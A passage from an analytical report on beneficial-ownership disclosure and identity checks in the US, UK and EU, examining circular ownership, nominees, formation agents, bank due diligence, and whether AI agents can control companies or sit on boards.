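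| If no owner qualifies | No separate fallback, but senior officers count as having substantial control | A statement that gives the reasons, and the names of the senior managing officials | A statement that the company has no such person |

All three systems depend on somebody giving a true answer, and they differ in who checks it.

### Why the United States exempted its own companies

The Treasury's main argument is cost. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Secretary Scott Bessent described the reporting as a burden on "millions of law-abiding business owners". The interim version of the rule, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), put the labor cost of initial reports at $21.7 billion in the first year. According to PPC Land's *FinCEN drops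 US ownership filings* (2026), the exemption saves about $9 billion a year, or roughly $280 for each of the 32 million companies.

That figure is a five-year average that includes the expensive first year. FinCEN's estimates imply that once every company had filed, the cost would be $5.6 billion a year, or about $175 per company. FinCEN also estimated that businesses had already incurred about 40 per cent of the first-year cost. A company with simple ownership would have needed about 90 minutes to complete its first report. The total is large mainly because there are so many companies, most of them small and honest.

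The Treasury also argues that investigators have other sources. FinCEN's questions and answers, *Final Rule* (2026), point to the Customer Due Diligence Rule, which still requires banks to ask corporate customers for their beneficial owners. But an investigator has to know which bank to ask, and banks have lost a database that they hoped would help with those checks, as Sanneh reported in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (2026). FinCEN has also loosened the bank rule. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* describes a February 2026 order under which a bank no longer has to identify a customer's owners each time it opens another account. It has to do so only for the first account, when new facts cast doubt on the earlier answers, or when its own risk procedures call for a check.

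Another reason is that the Treasury considers companies formed abroad the greater danger. The FACT Coalition's *Criminals Get Free Pass in Treasury's Rule Rolling Back Protections*, a statement by a group that campaigns for financial transparency, replies that both foreign and domestic criminals commonly use American companies. It quotes the head of the National District Attorneys Association, who says the exemption has "significantly hindered" prosecutors trying to tell criminals from legitimate businesses. If the statement is right, where a company was formed is a poor guide to the risk it poses.

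The exemption may also be unlawful. The Act lets the Treasury exempt any "class of entities" if reports from them would not serve the public interest and would not be highly useful to investigators. *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule* (Leddy, 2026) explains that the department reads the Act as calling for a "balancing test" between useful information and the burden on business. On 27 October 2026, the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) puts the share of businesses exempted at 99.9 per cent, which fits the figures above, since 20,000 is about 0.06 per cent of 32 million. The Act sets no limit on the size of an exempt class, but Congress also wrote 23 specific exemptions into it, most of which would have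 been pointless if it had expected the Treasury to exempt every American company.

The states have an even better argument against the deletion, because the Act requires FinCEN to keep the required information on each reporting company for at least five years after the company ceases to exist. The Treasury could reply that exempt companies are no longer reporting companies, but they were reporting companies when they filed. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, the states have asked the court to halt the deletion while the case proceeds, and it is unclear whether FinCEN has begun.

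More than two dozen Republican attorneys general object to the Act itself, arguing that the power to regulate companies belongs to the states (Bloomberg Law, *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review*, 2026). But a federal appeals court held in December 2025 that the Act is, on its face, within Congress's power over commerce. The Supreme Court has since declined to hear two challenges (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*). The states have done little to replace the federal register. New York's LLC Transparency Act, the first state law of this kind, took effect with a narrower scope than its drafters intended (Pillsbury, 2026).

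The exemption has also somewhat weakened the United States' standing abroad. In 2024 FATF raised its rating of the country's rules on ownership transparency because of the Act. But in an evaluation based on a March 2026 visit, FATF (2026) rated the country's performance on transparency and beneficial ownership "Low" and placed it under enhanced follow-up, according to Pycraft (2026), in *FATF US evaluation 2026*.

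### Two ways to calculate an indirect stake

A 25 per cent threshold is easy to apply when a human holds the shares directly. When the human holds them through another company, whether they meet the threshold depends on the method used. Suppose Maria owns 60 per cent of a holding company, which owns 40 per cent of a target company.

One method multiplies the percentages (0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24), which gives Maria 24 per cent, just under the threshold. This measures her economic share. If the target pays out $1 million in dividends, the holding company receives $400,000, and if it passes all of that on, Maria receives $240,000.

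The other method traces control. Maria has a majority in the holding company, so she can normally decide how it votes its whole 40 per cent of the target. This method therefore counts her as having 40 per cent.

British law traces control, so a person with a majority stake in a company indirectly holds that company's shares in other companies. Maria therefore counts as holding 40 per cent. If the holding company is British and files its own ownership details, the target's entry will normally name the holding company, and the reader has to look in the holding company's entry to find Maria.

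The EU regulation requires multiplying the ownership stakes along a chain of companies, but it adds a rule for chains that combine control at one level with ownership at another. Maria controls the holding company because she owns more than half of it, and the holding company owns more than 25 per cent of the target. The added rule therefore makes her a beneficial owner of the target, even though multiplying the stakes gives 24 per cent.

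The Corporate Transparency Act requires neither method. Its phrase "owns or controls" probably covers Maria, who owns 24 per cent of the target but controls the votes on 40 per cent. The American bank rule refers only to owning 25 per cent or more, which suggests multiplication. A bank could therefore leave Maria out unless it names her as the person who runs the target.

Tracing control can also miss people. If Maria owned 30 per cent of a holding company that owned all of the target, multiplication would give 30 per cent and identify her. Tracing would not identify her unless she dominated the holding company in some other way, because she has no majority in it. The EU combines the two methods and identifies her in both cases, but its rule is more complicated.

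### Companies that own each other

Both methods assume that the chain of ownership ends with a human, but in circular ownership it may not. Tax Justice Network gives the example of a man, John, who owns one company, which owns a second. If John transfers his shares in the first company to the second, each company owns the other and no human owns either. Multiplying percentages around the circle never reaches a person, so every human's share is zero. Tracing majority stakes leads from each company back to the other.

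FATF's second question leads to John, who controls both companies by other means because he still manages their bank accounts, signs their contracts and makes their main decisions. An examiner who finds circular ownership should therefore stop calculating ownership shares and find out who acts for the companies.

Partial circles are harder to spot because they do produce a number. Suppose Dana owns 20 per cent of a company called North. North owns all of a second company, South, and South owns the other 80 per cent of North. An examiner who looks only at Dana's direct holding will record 20 per cent, which is under the threshold. But Dana also has an indirect share through South. Her 20 per cent of North gives her 20 per cent of South, and South's 80 per cent of North turns that into another 16 per cent of North, for a total of 36. The next time around the circle adds 12.8 per cent, and so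 on. If *d* is Dana's full share of North, then

*d* = 0.20 + 0.80 × *d*, so *d* = 0.20 / 0.20 = 1.

Dana's economic share is 100 per cent because no other human receives anything. If North and South are Delaware corporations, Dana's 20 per cent also carries all the votes that count, because Delaware does not let a corporation's majority-owned subsidiary vote the parent's shares. British law generally forbids a subsidiary from owning shares in its parent.

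If an AI agent did everything that John does, the calculation would still give zero, but the answer to the second question would no longer be a human. The problem would then be that no human controls the company, and the circle would only make that easier to overlook.

### Running the questions on Company A and Company B

Company A's shareholder owns 100 per cent of it, so a bank following FATF's order would identify her at the first question. The bank would go on to the second question only if it doubted that she was in charge, and nothing in the company's papers would give it reason to doubt that. She is also the sole director, so she would be the fallback official too.

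Even an examiner who knew that the shareholder approved everything without reading it would have nowhere to record the AI agent. If a human consultant were in the agent's place, the company would have to report the consultant alongside the shareholder. Under British guidance, a person outside the board who regularly directs or influences a significant section of it is likely to have significant influence or control, and the American definition of substantial control is broad enough to cover such a person too. But the American definition covers only an "individual", and the British register accepts only humans and certain legal entities, while an AI agent has no date of birth, nationality or passport number to enter.

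The American exclusion for nominees does not help either. Like FATF's definition of a nominee, it applies only to somebody who acts for another person (here, "on behalf of another individual"), so the shareholder remains the beneficial owner. Her entry is accurate but does not show who makes the decisions.

Company A now files nothing with FinCEN, because it is a Delaware corporation. Before the rollback, whether it had to report would have depended partly on how many people it employed. The Act exempts companies that have more than 20 full-time employees and a physical office in the United States, and more than $5 million in sales. Company A easily meets the sales test, but a company that leaves its work to software may have only a handful of employees. If so, the original rule would have required it to report, while exempting a competitor with the same sales and a larger staff.

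None of the three questions identifies a human at Company B. It has no members, so nobody has an ownership interest. Its only controller is the AI agent, which is not a natural person. The senior managing official would be whoever runs the company, which is also the agent.

If Company B were British, it could state that it had no person with significant control. Under the EU regulation, it would have to explain why it could identify no beneficial owner. It could mention the AI agent there, but it would have no human official to name. Neither statement would permit the company to operate without humans, but neither rule requires a company to have a beneficial owner in order to exist. As a Delaware LLC, Company B is exempt from the American reporting rule and files nothing. Under the original rule, it would have had to update its report when its last member left, so investigators might have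 learned that no human remained.

An American bank is the more serious obstacle. The bank rule requires a company to name any individual who owns 25 per cent or more of it, and also one individual with significant responsibility for managing it, such as a chief executive or treasurer. Company B cannot truthfully name such a manager, so a bank should refuse to open an account for it. But if Company B opened its account while it still had a human member, the bank may not ask again until it learns of a change or its own procedures call for a check. A company could also complete the form without revealing who makes its decisions, by appointing a human treasurer with no real say and naming that person.

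These rules would not stop Company A from making the test purchase. The competitor's new beneficial owner would be Company A's shareholder, who would hold 100 per cent under either method of calculation. Company B would probably struggle to borrow $200 million, because a lender would ask for a human who owns or controls it and find none. If Company B already had the money in an account, no beneficial-ownership rule would forbid the purchase, and the competitor would then have no beneficial owner either.

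### Counting whoever benefits

Andres Knobel, in the Tax Justice Network analysis, distinguishes four situations in which AI is involved in setting up or running companies:

- A human controls the company but uses AI to invent a false identity for the register. Knobel compares this to an ordinary nominee, except that the nominee does not exist.
- A human controls the companies but AI automates their creation, choosing names and countries and perhaps completing the registration. This resembles the existing trade in ready-made companies, and Knobel would regulate it in the same way.
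- A human or a company registers the business but lets only AI control it.
- AI both registers and controls the company, with no human involved.

The first two situations need better checks at the register but no new definition, because each has a human controller. Knobel suggests that countries wanting to keep AI systems from registering companies adopt tests like those websites use to tell humans from software, but concedes that AI may learn to pass them. The definition itself is difficult to apply to the last two situations. Company A resembles the third, although its shareholder keeps the power to intervene. Company B belongs to the third or the fourth, depending on who registered it.

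One shortcut is to treat the founder as the beneficial owner based on ownership alone, even if the founder has no influence over the company's decisions. This works for Company A, but it fails if the founder owns nothing, as when somebody asks an open-source AI system to make money and the system sets up companies on its own initiative.

Knobel proposes adding financial benefit to ownership and control as a criterion for identifying beneficial owners. Any human who benefits from an AI-controlled company, especially financially, would then be a beneficial owner. Colombia already considers benefits such as the right to dividends, and the EU regulation counts rights to a share of profits as part of an ownership interest. Registers might have to collect information on assets, bank accounts, dividends and other payments. Knobel also suggests that these beneficial owners could be liable for harm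 the company causes, so that at least one human would be accountable.

The proposal is most useful when money reaches a human who holds no shares. If the companies in the open-source example send their earnings to the person who made the request, the payments identify that person even if the share register does not. The proposal adds little for Company A, because the shareholder who receives the profits is already on record.

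Company B is a harder case. Suppose it makes $5 million a year before paying for computing power, spends $3 million on computing and keeps $2 million to expand. It has no members, so nobody receives a dividend. Read broadly, the benefit test would still cover many people, including the shareholders of the computing supplier, the company's landlord and any employees. None of them has anything to do with how Company B behaves, and making them liable would be unfair. A workable law would have to exclude people who are merely paid a normal price for goods or work, much as the American definition excludes employees and creditors, but then nobody would meet the test.

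Knobel assumes that humans who create AI-controlled companies will keep trying to profit from them. That is plausible for most such companies, and a hidden recipient is probably more common than no recipient. But some organisations, such as charities, already pay no profits to anyone. For these, the law usually requires human trustees, whom a regulator or court can hold to their duties, rather than a search for an owner. The benefit test would leave Company B's entry blank, but the payment records that Knobel wants registers to collect would at least show an investigator where its money goes.

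## Checking whether the declared owner is real

A company can name anybody as its owner, so the value of a disclosure rule depends on how well the declaration is checked. Three institutions can ask the named person for proof: the registry that records the company, the formation agent (a firm that sets up companies for clients) and the bank that opens the account. Each can find out fairly easily whether the person exists, but finding out whether that person really owns the company is much harder, and finding out who makes its decisions is harder still.

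### The British register before identity checks

Britain has published the names of companies' controllers since 2016, but for almost ten years Companies House, the national registry, had no power to check them. Anyone could download the whole register, and outsiders soon began checking it for entries that could not be true.

A November 2016 analysis found 2,160 beneficial owners with a birth date in 2016, and others with birth dates as late as the year 9988, according to Open Ownership's *Learning the lessons from the UK’s public beneficial ownership register*. Most of those listed as born in 2016 were probably adults who had typed the current year by mistake. Companies House responded by adding a prompt that appears when someone enters an age below 16 or above 100.

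For *Groundbreaking analysis of the owners of UK companies* (2018), Global Witness worked with volunteer data scientists to compare the UK's register of company owners with other datasets. It found that after two years of the register, 87 per cent of companies had named at least one owner, but thousands had filed suspicious entries or not complied. The register listed about 4,000 owners under the age of two, including one not yet born, according to Comsure's *Analysing the UK Register* (2021). In a further audit, *UK faces serious corruption and money laundering risks*, Global Witness counted 336,224 companies declaring no beneficial owner, 8,872 naming a foreign company as their ultimate owner and 487 in circular ownership structures. Another 6,711 had an owner who controlled more than 100 companies.

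Not all of these numbers are evidence of wrongdoing. A company may lawfully declare that it has no owner if nobody reaches the threshold, as with the five siblings' restaurant. The 6,711 companies are more suspicious, because a person who controls over 100 companies may well be a nominee. But counting companies per owner only catches nominees who act for many companies, because someone who lends their name to a single company looks like any other owner.

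### Identity checks in Britain since November 2025

On 18 November 2025, Companies House made identity checks compulsory for directors, people with significant control and members of limited liability partnerships. The checks cover only one question, "Is this person who they say they are?", as ACCA, the accountants' professional body, puts it in its guide *Companies House identity verification* (2025).

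People prove their identity online or through an authorised agent and receive a personal code, which they attach to each of their appointments. A new company cannot register until its directors have done this, and its controllers then have 14 days to do the same. Existing directors had to verify their identity when their company filed its next annual statement.

A year later, Companies House had verified more than 12 million appointments, according to its *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). On 11 November, 88.1 per cent of live companies had complied and another 11.4 per cent were on a route towards compliance or enforcement, Salvador (2026) reports in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*. The checks also led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data.

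These figures show how many people have proved who they are, not how many false owners the checks have removed, though there are some indirect signs of that. In the fortnight after the checks became compulsory, companies changed their registered controllers almost twice as often as a year earlier, according to Companies House's *Third progress report* (2026). Applications to remove companies from the register rose by 24 per cent over the following months. Some of these companies may have been hiding somebody, but others were probably just tidying their records.

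*Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought*, by the compliance software company Shareflo, is an attempt to estimate how many named directors cannot pass identity verification. Shareflo examined more than 3 million active private companies and found 52,397 that were seriously late with their annual statement on 1 September 2026 but had not been similarly late a year before. By 19 September, 33,675 of these, about 1 per cent of all the companies examined, were still late and had at least one director with no sign of having verified their identity. Shareflo suspects that many of these directors are unable to prove their identity, but concedes that the data do not show that any particular company is fraudulent. A director who had lost interest in a failing business might also leave the statement unfiled and their identity unverified.

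Enforcement has been mild so far. Companies House sent 983,000 letters about non-compliance between November 2025 and May 2026, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026), and in May 183,000 controllers were in default. The first convictions came in September, when a London court fined three directors between £80 and £307, according to the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). All three were real people. Two had verified late, and the third had verified on time but let an unverified colleague keep acting as a director.

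The checks also have gaps. Spotlight on Corruption notes that the government has set no date for covering limited partnerships, companies that act as directors, companies that are members of limited liability partnerships, or the officers of companies that control other companies. Forged and stolen identities are a risk to any such check. In September 2026, Companies House joined a national database of known frauds (Liang, 2026, *Companies House gains access to UK's National Fraud Database*).

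No independent assessment of the new system has appeared yet. In 2018 FATF criticised the register's lack of verified information, and it will evaluate the UK again in 2027. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, is studying whether the changes have made the register more reliable (*Reforms to Companies House*).

### Who may look at a register

Campaigners could audit the British register because it was open to everyone. A 2018 EU directive also required member states to let any member of the public see who owned a company. On 22 November 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck that requirement down in two joined cases from Luxembourg, *WM and Sovim SA v Luxembourg Business Registers*.

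One of the claimants said that publication exposed him and his family to risks such as kidnapping and extortion. The Court's reasoning applied to ordinary owners too, because an entry reveals something about a person's wealth and investments, an unlimited number of strangers can read it, and nobody can recall the information once others have copied it. The Court accepted that the fight against money laundering can justify a serious interference with privacy, but it held that opening the registers to everyone went further than was strictly necessary. The European Commission had argued that a "legitimate interest" in seeing the data was too difficult to define, but the Court said this difficulty did not justify admitting the whole public. It added that journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering do have such an interest.

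Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers to the public within days. Journalists and anti-corruption groups objected that they could no longer search a whole register at once. For the 2021 OpenLux investigation, *Le Monde* and its partners had copied Luxembourg's register in bulk to search it by owner. A reporter who must apply for access and ask about one company at a time has to suspect a company before looking it up.

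The Court's privacy argument is strong for a family that owns a bakery, and the new EU rules reasonably address it by limiting public access to people with a legitimate interest. But access to single entries does not replace access to the whole register, because detecting circular ownership, or one person fronting for hundreds of companies, requires comparing many entries. If outsiders can no longer do this, the authorities have to.

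### Formation agents

Many founders pay a formation agent to file the papers and never deal with a registry. The agent may be the only one who can ask for a passport.

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether agents ask clients for proof of identity. Posing as 21 fictitious consultants, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. They requested a company in every email, and in nearly all of them also asked what identity documents the firm would need. The researchers assigned different versions of the email at random so that they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording. They counted a firm as fully compliant if it asked for a notarised or certified copy of an official photo identity document.

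Of the firms that replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for none at all. In the international part of the experiment, a customer would have had to approach about 12 firms, on average, to get an offer of a company with no documents. The main results from that part, as shares of all emails sent, were:

| Version of the email | Emails | No reply | Certified ID required | No ID required |
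|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer from a low-risk country | 1,118 | 44.9% | 18.9% | 8.7% |
| Mentions the international rule on identification | 391 | 48.6% | 16.9% | 9.0% |
| Mentions the rule and possible penalties | 383 | 49.6% | 15.9% | 7.6% |
| Offers extra money for confidentiality | 381 | 49.9% | 14.2% | 6.0% |
| Signs of corruption | 429 | 53.6% | 15.2% | 8.9% |
| Signs of terrorist financing | 425 | 58.1% | 15.3% | 5.4% |

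Reminding firms of the rule did not make them more likely to follow it. Firms replied less often to riskier customers, but those that replied were no more careful with them. The researchers emphasise that offering extra money reduced demands for certified documents. But the share of firms asking for no documents also fell, so the table does not show that money made anonymous companies easier to get.

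American firms did worst. In the separate American sample, 41.5 per cent of the firms that replied required no documents, compared with 16.5 per cent in the international sample. Only 10 of 1,722 American firms asked for notarised documents. Firms in tax havens did much better than firms in rich countries, and several countries that regulate formation agents had near-perfect records. This suggests that the check can work when the law requires agents to carry it out and inspectors may visit.

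The emails in that experiment date from 2010 and 2011. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a repeat in 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 approaches. The share of approaches that led to an offer with no identification required rose from 8.7 to 10 per cent, while the share that met a demand for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. The two rounds used different pools of firms, so the apparent decline in checking may not be real. But there is no sign that checking improved over a decade in which many countries tightened their rules.

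Britain has since increased its supervision of agents. Since March 2025, agents have been able to register with Companies House as authorised providers, which lets them verify clients' identities. They must be based in the UK and answer to an anti-money-laundering supervisor. By March 2026 they had verified 783,000 people, and Companies House had removed 56 agents from the scheme and suspended 74. But agents earn their fees from the people they check, which weakens the scheme. Companies House lists complicit agents and "front directors" among the common forms of abuse. It also describes three connected firms that the High Court shut down after they helped to register more than 11,000 companies, mainly for clients in China, without any anti-money-laundering checks.

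### Banks

A bank has more power than a registry because a company can hardly trade without an account. Under the American bank rule, in force since 2018, the bank collects the address, date of birth and Social Security or similar number of each person the company names, then verifies that person's identity (Troutman, 2026).

The bank does not have to verify that the person is really the owner. It may rely on what the company tells it, unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on the answer. FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (February 2026) relaxed the rule by reducing how often a bank has to ask, but it did not change what the bank has to verify. The repeated questions were a nuisance for an honest company with ten accounts, but they also gave the bank a chance to find out that a company had changed hands since opening its first account.

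The *Global Shell Games* researchers have also tested banks. They set up 12 companies around the world and wrote to 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries that could arrange accounts, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). Some of the companies came from places associated with corruption, terrorism or tax evasion, and others from places such as New Zealand. Their stated yearly revenue ranged from $500,000 to $30 million.

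The published study, *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), found that banks treated risky and innocuous companies almost alike, and that the amount of money on offer made no difference. One explanation it discusses is that banks follow routines instead of weighing each case. In the early results that ICIJ reported, about a third of the replies that asked for documents did not say that these had to identify the beneficial owner, so papers from any representative might have been enough.

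The experiment measured how banks answered an email, and some might have asked for more information before opening an account. But FATF's own executive secretary, David Lewis, was at least as critical in 2019, when he said there was "a 100% failure rate" for the preventive measures expected from banks (quoted by Findley and colleagues).

If banks do work by routine, they should be better at catching an incomplete form than a misleading one. They are likely to stop an application that leaves out the manager's name, but unlikely to stop one that names a powerless treasurer with a valid passport.

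### Real people who do not decide

Ana, who fronted for the banned fraudster Karl, would pass all of these checks, because she exists, her passport is genuine and she holds the shares. British law would require the company to register Karl too. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) gives the comparable example of a relative who no longer runs the business but still approves its major decisions. But Companies House can only verify a controller someone has declared, and neither Ana nor Karl will declare him.

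The experiments did not measure how often an agent or a bank would realize that Ana takes orders from somebody else. The researchers posed as customers and counted who asked for documents, but they did not present a real nominee with genuine papers. Nielson and Sharman's emails showed that nominees are easy to hire, but not how often anyone detects them. Agents and banks probably detect nominees less often than missing documents, because a nominee's file is complete.

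The studies offer even less evidence about AI agents, which they were not designed to cover. Some methods for exposing human nominees should still work. Someone who fronted for 300 AI-directed companies would be as easy to spot as someone who fronted for 300 of Karl's. Britain's personal codes should make the count more reliable, since each code belongs to one verified human.

Other methods work only if the hidden controller is human. Police who suspect Ana can follow the money to Karl, find his messages on her phone or persuade her to testify against him. If she were simply approving an AI agent's proposals, the money trail would end with her and she would have nobody to testify against. An investigator would need evidence that none of the identity checks described here collects, such as the company's contract for the AI system, its computing bills and the record of how long she took to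 approve each decision.

### Taking Company A and Company B through the checks

Company A's shareholder would have no trouble with any of these checks. Delaware's registry does not require proof of who owns a company. If Company A were British, she would verify her identity once and attach her code to both of her roles. Her passport would satisfy a careful formation agent and her bank.

The test purchase gives a bank its best chance to learn more. A lender considering so large a loan to so small a company would want to discuss the plan with the person in charge, and an owner who had not read it might struggle to answer questions about it. But no identity rule requires this conversation, which is part of the lending decision. If the owner answered well enough, or said that she relied on an AI agent, the lender could still make the loan.

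Company B could not register as an ordinary British company, because it has no human director to verify. A limited liability partnership whose members are all companies would be a closer match, and British identity checks do not yet cover corporate members. Lawmakers who want to stop companies like Company B would have to extend the checks to them. Under another British rule, scheduled for the end of 2026, only a verified officer or employee, or an authorised agent, could file documents for a company, according to the law firm CMS. That would help by preventing an AI agent from dealing with the registry on its own.

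In Delaware, the bank is the most likely obstacle. A routine check of a first application should catch that the manager's name is missing, though the email experiments suggest that some banks might miss it.

If Company B already had an account, the result would depend on whether the bank learned that the last member had died or resigned. After a death, an executor would probably write to the bank. The letter would call for a fresh check because it would "reasonably call into question" the earlier answers, which is the test given in Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026). If the last member resigned under a private operating agreement, the bank might not receive a letter.

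Even then, a $200 million payment from a company that had never made a similar one should lead a bank to review the account under its own risk procedures. The bank would ask to speak to the person in charge. Company B has no such person, and a bank that took its duties seriously would hold the payment until it found someone in charge.

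## Checking who may be a director or manager

American LLC statutes generally don't require a human manager, so a bank that asks to speak to the person in charge of Company B will find nobody. Corporation statutes, however, usually require at least one director to be a natural person, so a registrar or a bank can check the list of directors against this rule and turn away a company that doesn't comply.

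### Which positions only a human can hold

Delaware, California and Nevada require every company director to be human, according to the legal blog post *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*. *Artificial Intelligence and the Management of Stock Corporations* (Jung, 2024) lists Germany, Switzerland and Hungary as having the same rule. French and British law, however, let one company serve as a director of another.

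| Company | Position | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware corporation | Director | Humans only ("each of whom shall be a natural person") |
| German stock corporation | Member of the management board | Only a natural person with full legal capacity |
| Swiss or Hungarian stock corporation | Director | Humans only |
| French stock corporation | Director | A human, or a company acting through a human representative |
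| UK company | Director | Any legal person, but at least one director must be "a natural person" |
| Delaware LLC | Manager | Any "person", including another company |

The German requirement of full legal capacity also excludes children. The requirement appears in the copy of the statute kept by ZAAR, a labour-law research centre in Munich.

Jung explains that appointing an AI agent as a director is void in both groups of countries, even where companies can hold board seats, because an AI system is not a legal person, human or otherwise. The clauses in the Ohio and Missouri bills that would void the appointment of an AI director would therefore change very little for corporations.

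Anyone checking a Delaware corporation should read its charter as well as its list of directors, because the Delaware Code allows a charter to give the board's powers to some other "person or persons". This provision does not repeat the word "natural", so one could argue that another company may exercise those powers. The section on officers, such as the chief executive, does not require them to be human either. In both cases, the obstacle for an AI agent is that it is not a person of any kind.

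### The unfinished British reform

British law has become stricter in stages. Until 2006 it set no limit on companies serving as directors, according to a blog post from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2017). The *Companies Act 2006* then required at least one human director. If a company has none, the government can order it to appoint one within one to three months, and ignoring the order is an offence. In 2015 Parliament passed a further section requiring every director to be a natural person, apart from exceptions that ministers may allow. Any other appointment would be void.

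That section was still not in force in August 2026. The law firm Gateley describes it as not yet in force, and the official text of the act, current to 17 August, shows it as operating only "for specified purposes". Companies House's transition plan, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act*, which it updated on 5 August, treats the limits as a future change and gives no date. Once they apply, a company will be able to serve as a director only if it is a UK entity and all its own directors are humans with verified identities. (The plan also puts the rule on who may file documents for a company at November 2027 or later, about a year after the date CMS gave.)

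Until the planned limits take effect, an American LLC managed by an AI agent could arguably sit on a British board alongside one human, because the act does not restrict who runs a company that serves as a director. The limits would exclude the LLC both because it is foreign and because it has no human board.

A void appointment does not necessarily undo what the company has done. Under the act, anything done by "a person acting as a director" is valid even if somebody later discovers a defect in the appointment. This protects a seller who dealt with a director without knowing that a court had banned him. But the provision refers to a person, so a seller who dealt only with an AI agent might not be able to rely on it.

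### An AI agent named as manager of an LLC

A Delaware LLC's manager need not be human, but the statute's list of persons does not mention software. On a literal reading, an operating agreement that names an AI agent as manager therefore does not appoint a manager.

A court would then have to decide who runs the company. If the court disregarded the clause, the default rule would apply and the members would manage the company. That would work for an LLC with human members, who could keep using the agent as a tool, but an LLC with no members would have nobody to act for it.

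Alternatively, the court could accept Bayern's argument that an operating agreement can give legal effect to a program's decisions. The agent would hold no office, but its decisions would bind the company. Bayern's comparison with a price index is strained here, because an index settles one agreed question, while a manager has to deal with matters nobody foresaw when writing the agreement.

If the agreement names a second company as manager, the appointment is valid, and the examiner has to ask who runs that company. Delaware's LLC statute has no equivalent of the planned British rule, which would require the second company to have a board of humans.

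### The reported AI board members

Since 2014, several organisations have announced that an AI system had joined their board or leadership team. Most of these systems had a title but no legally recognised position.

The earliest was VITAL, an algorithm that Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, used to assess investments. In *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards*, Kole (2024) counts VITAL as a board member. Jung calls the announcement a publicity stunt and says that VITAL was legally only an observer. Fortune (2024) likewise describes it as an algorithm, which a managing partner said helped the board.

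Alicia T., an AI system at the Nordic technology company Tieto, was even further from being a director. Jung reports that it joined the leadership team of a new business unit. Such a team is an internal arrangement, so the rules on who may be a director do not apply to it.

Kole also describes Aiden Insight, which International Holding Company (IHC) of Abu Dhabi introduced in 2024, as the first AI board member in the Middle East. According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's official statement, IHC created a "non-voting board observer position" for it. IHC (2025) still called the system an "AI Board Observer" when it released a second version. An observer can influence a board, as an adviser can, but only the directors make the decisions and are responsible for them.

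SKAI, at Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, is much harder to dismiss. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) presents SKAI as a "digital independent member" of its board "with voting rights". The system uses a Kazakh language model and analyses documents including the board's decisions since 2008. Ospanov's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025) reports that the government, the fund's only shareholder, elected SKAI, and that the fund notified the stock exchange that SKAI had joined as an independent director. The government's report *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* says that SKAI has since taken part, with voting rights, in a board meeting.

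The Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) appears to count SKAI as a director. Its notice *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025) put the board at six people on 25 September 2025, the day before SKAI joined. One more human joined in December, and KASE then reported eight members, a total that makes sense only if it includes SKAI. Samruk-Kazyna said that month that four of the eight were independent directors. Its board page lists four humans in those positions, so the fund does not seem to count SKAI as independent.

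Kazakhstan's company law does not appear to permit SKAI's appointment. "An individual only may be a member of the board of directors", according to the unofficial translation on Adilet, the country's legal database, and members may not transfer their functions to anyone else. When an association of minority shareholders questioned the appointment, the fund cited a special law under which its board consists of a chairperson and members elected by the sole shareholder. Ospanov replies that this provision settles who chooses the directors, not who is eligible, and that the general company law applies wherever the special law does not override it. Ospanov's reading is more convincing, so the appointment is probably invalid.

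It is also unclear how SKAI votes. Ospanov asks whether somebody else would sign its ballot when the board votes by post, and whether it would count towards the quorum, the minimum number of directors who must take part. If a human signs for it or sets up its participation, a court might treat that as the delegation the law forbids. The fund's board decides on bond issues and on buying 10 per cent or more of other companies, so an invalid decision could be expensive. Ospanov advises investors to seek a written promise of compensation if a court annuls a decision SKAI took part in.

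A court may never make such a ruling. A shareholder can challenge a board decision, but the only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI. A director who missed the meeting or voted against the decision can also sue, but would have to be willing to confront the government. SKAI's vote could change the result only if the seven human directors were almost evenly divided.

### Whether the law should go on requiring humans

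British law also bars people under 16, bankrupts, people subject to certain sanctions and anyone a court has banned, like Karl. These rules help to explain the requirement because they assume that a candidate has one continuing identity. Even if a court could ban an AI agent from office, its operator could install an identical copy the same day.

A human director also gives victims somebody to sue besides the company. In Jung's example, the board of a Swiss company introduces software to manage staff payments. The software fails to pay an employee's health insurance contributions, and the insurer refuses to cover the employee's treatment. The employee can claim compensation from the responsible directors if they prove that the directors were at fault and caused the loss. If the software were the only director, the board would have no member with money to pay that compensation.

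Jung also argues that AI handles rare and complex business decisions poorly and lacks empathy. This assessment of 2024 systems becomes weaker as AI improves, but the arguments about bans and compensation do not depend on how capable the system is.

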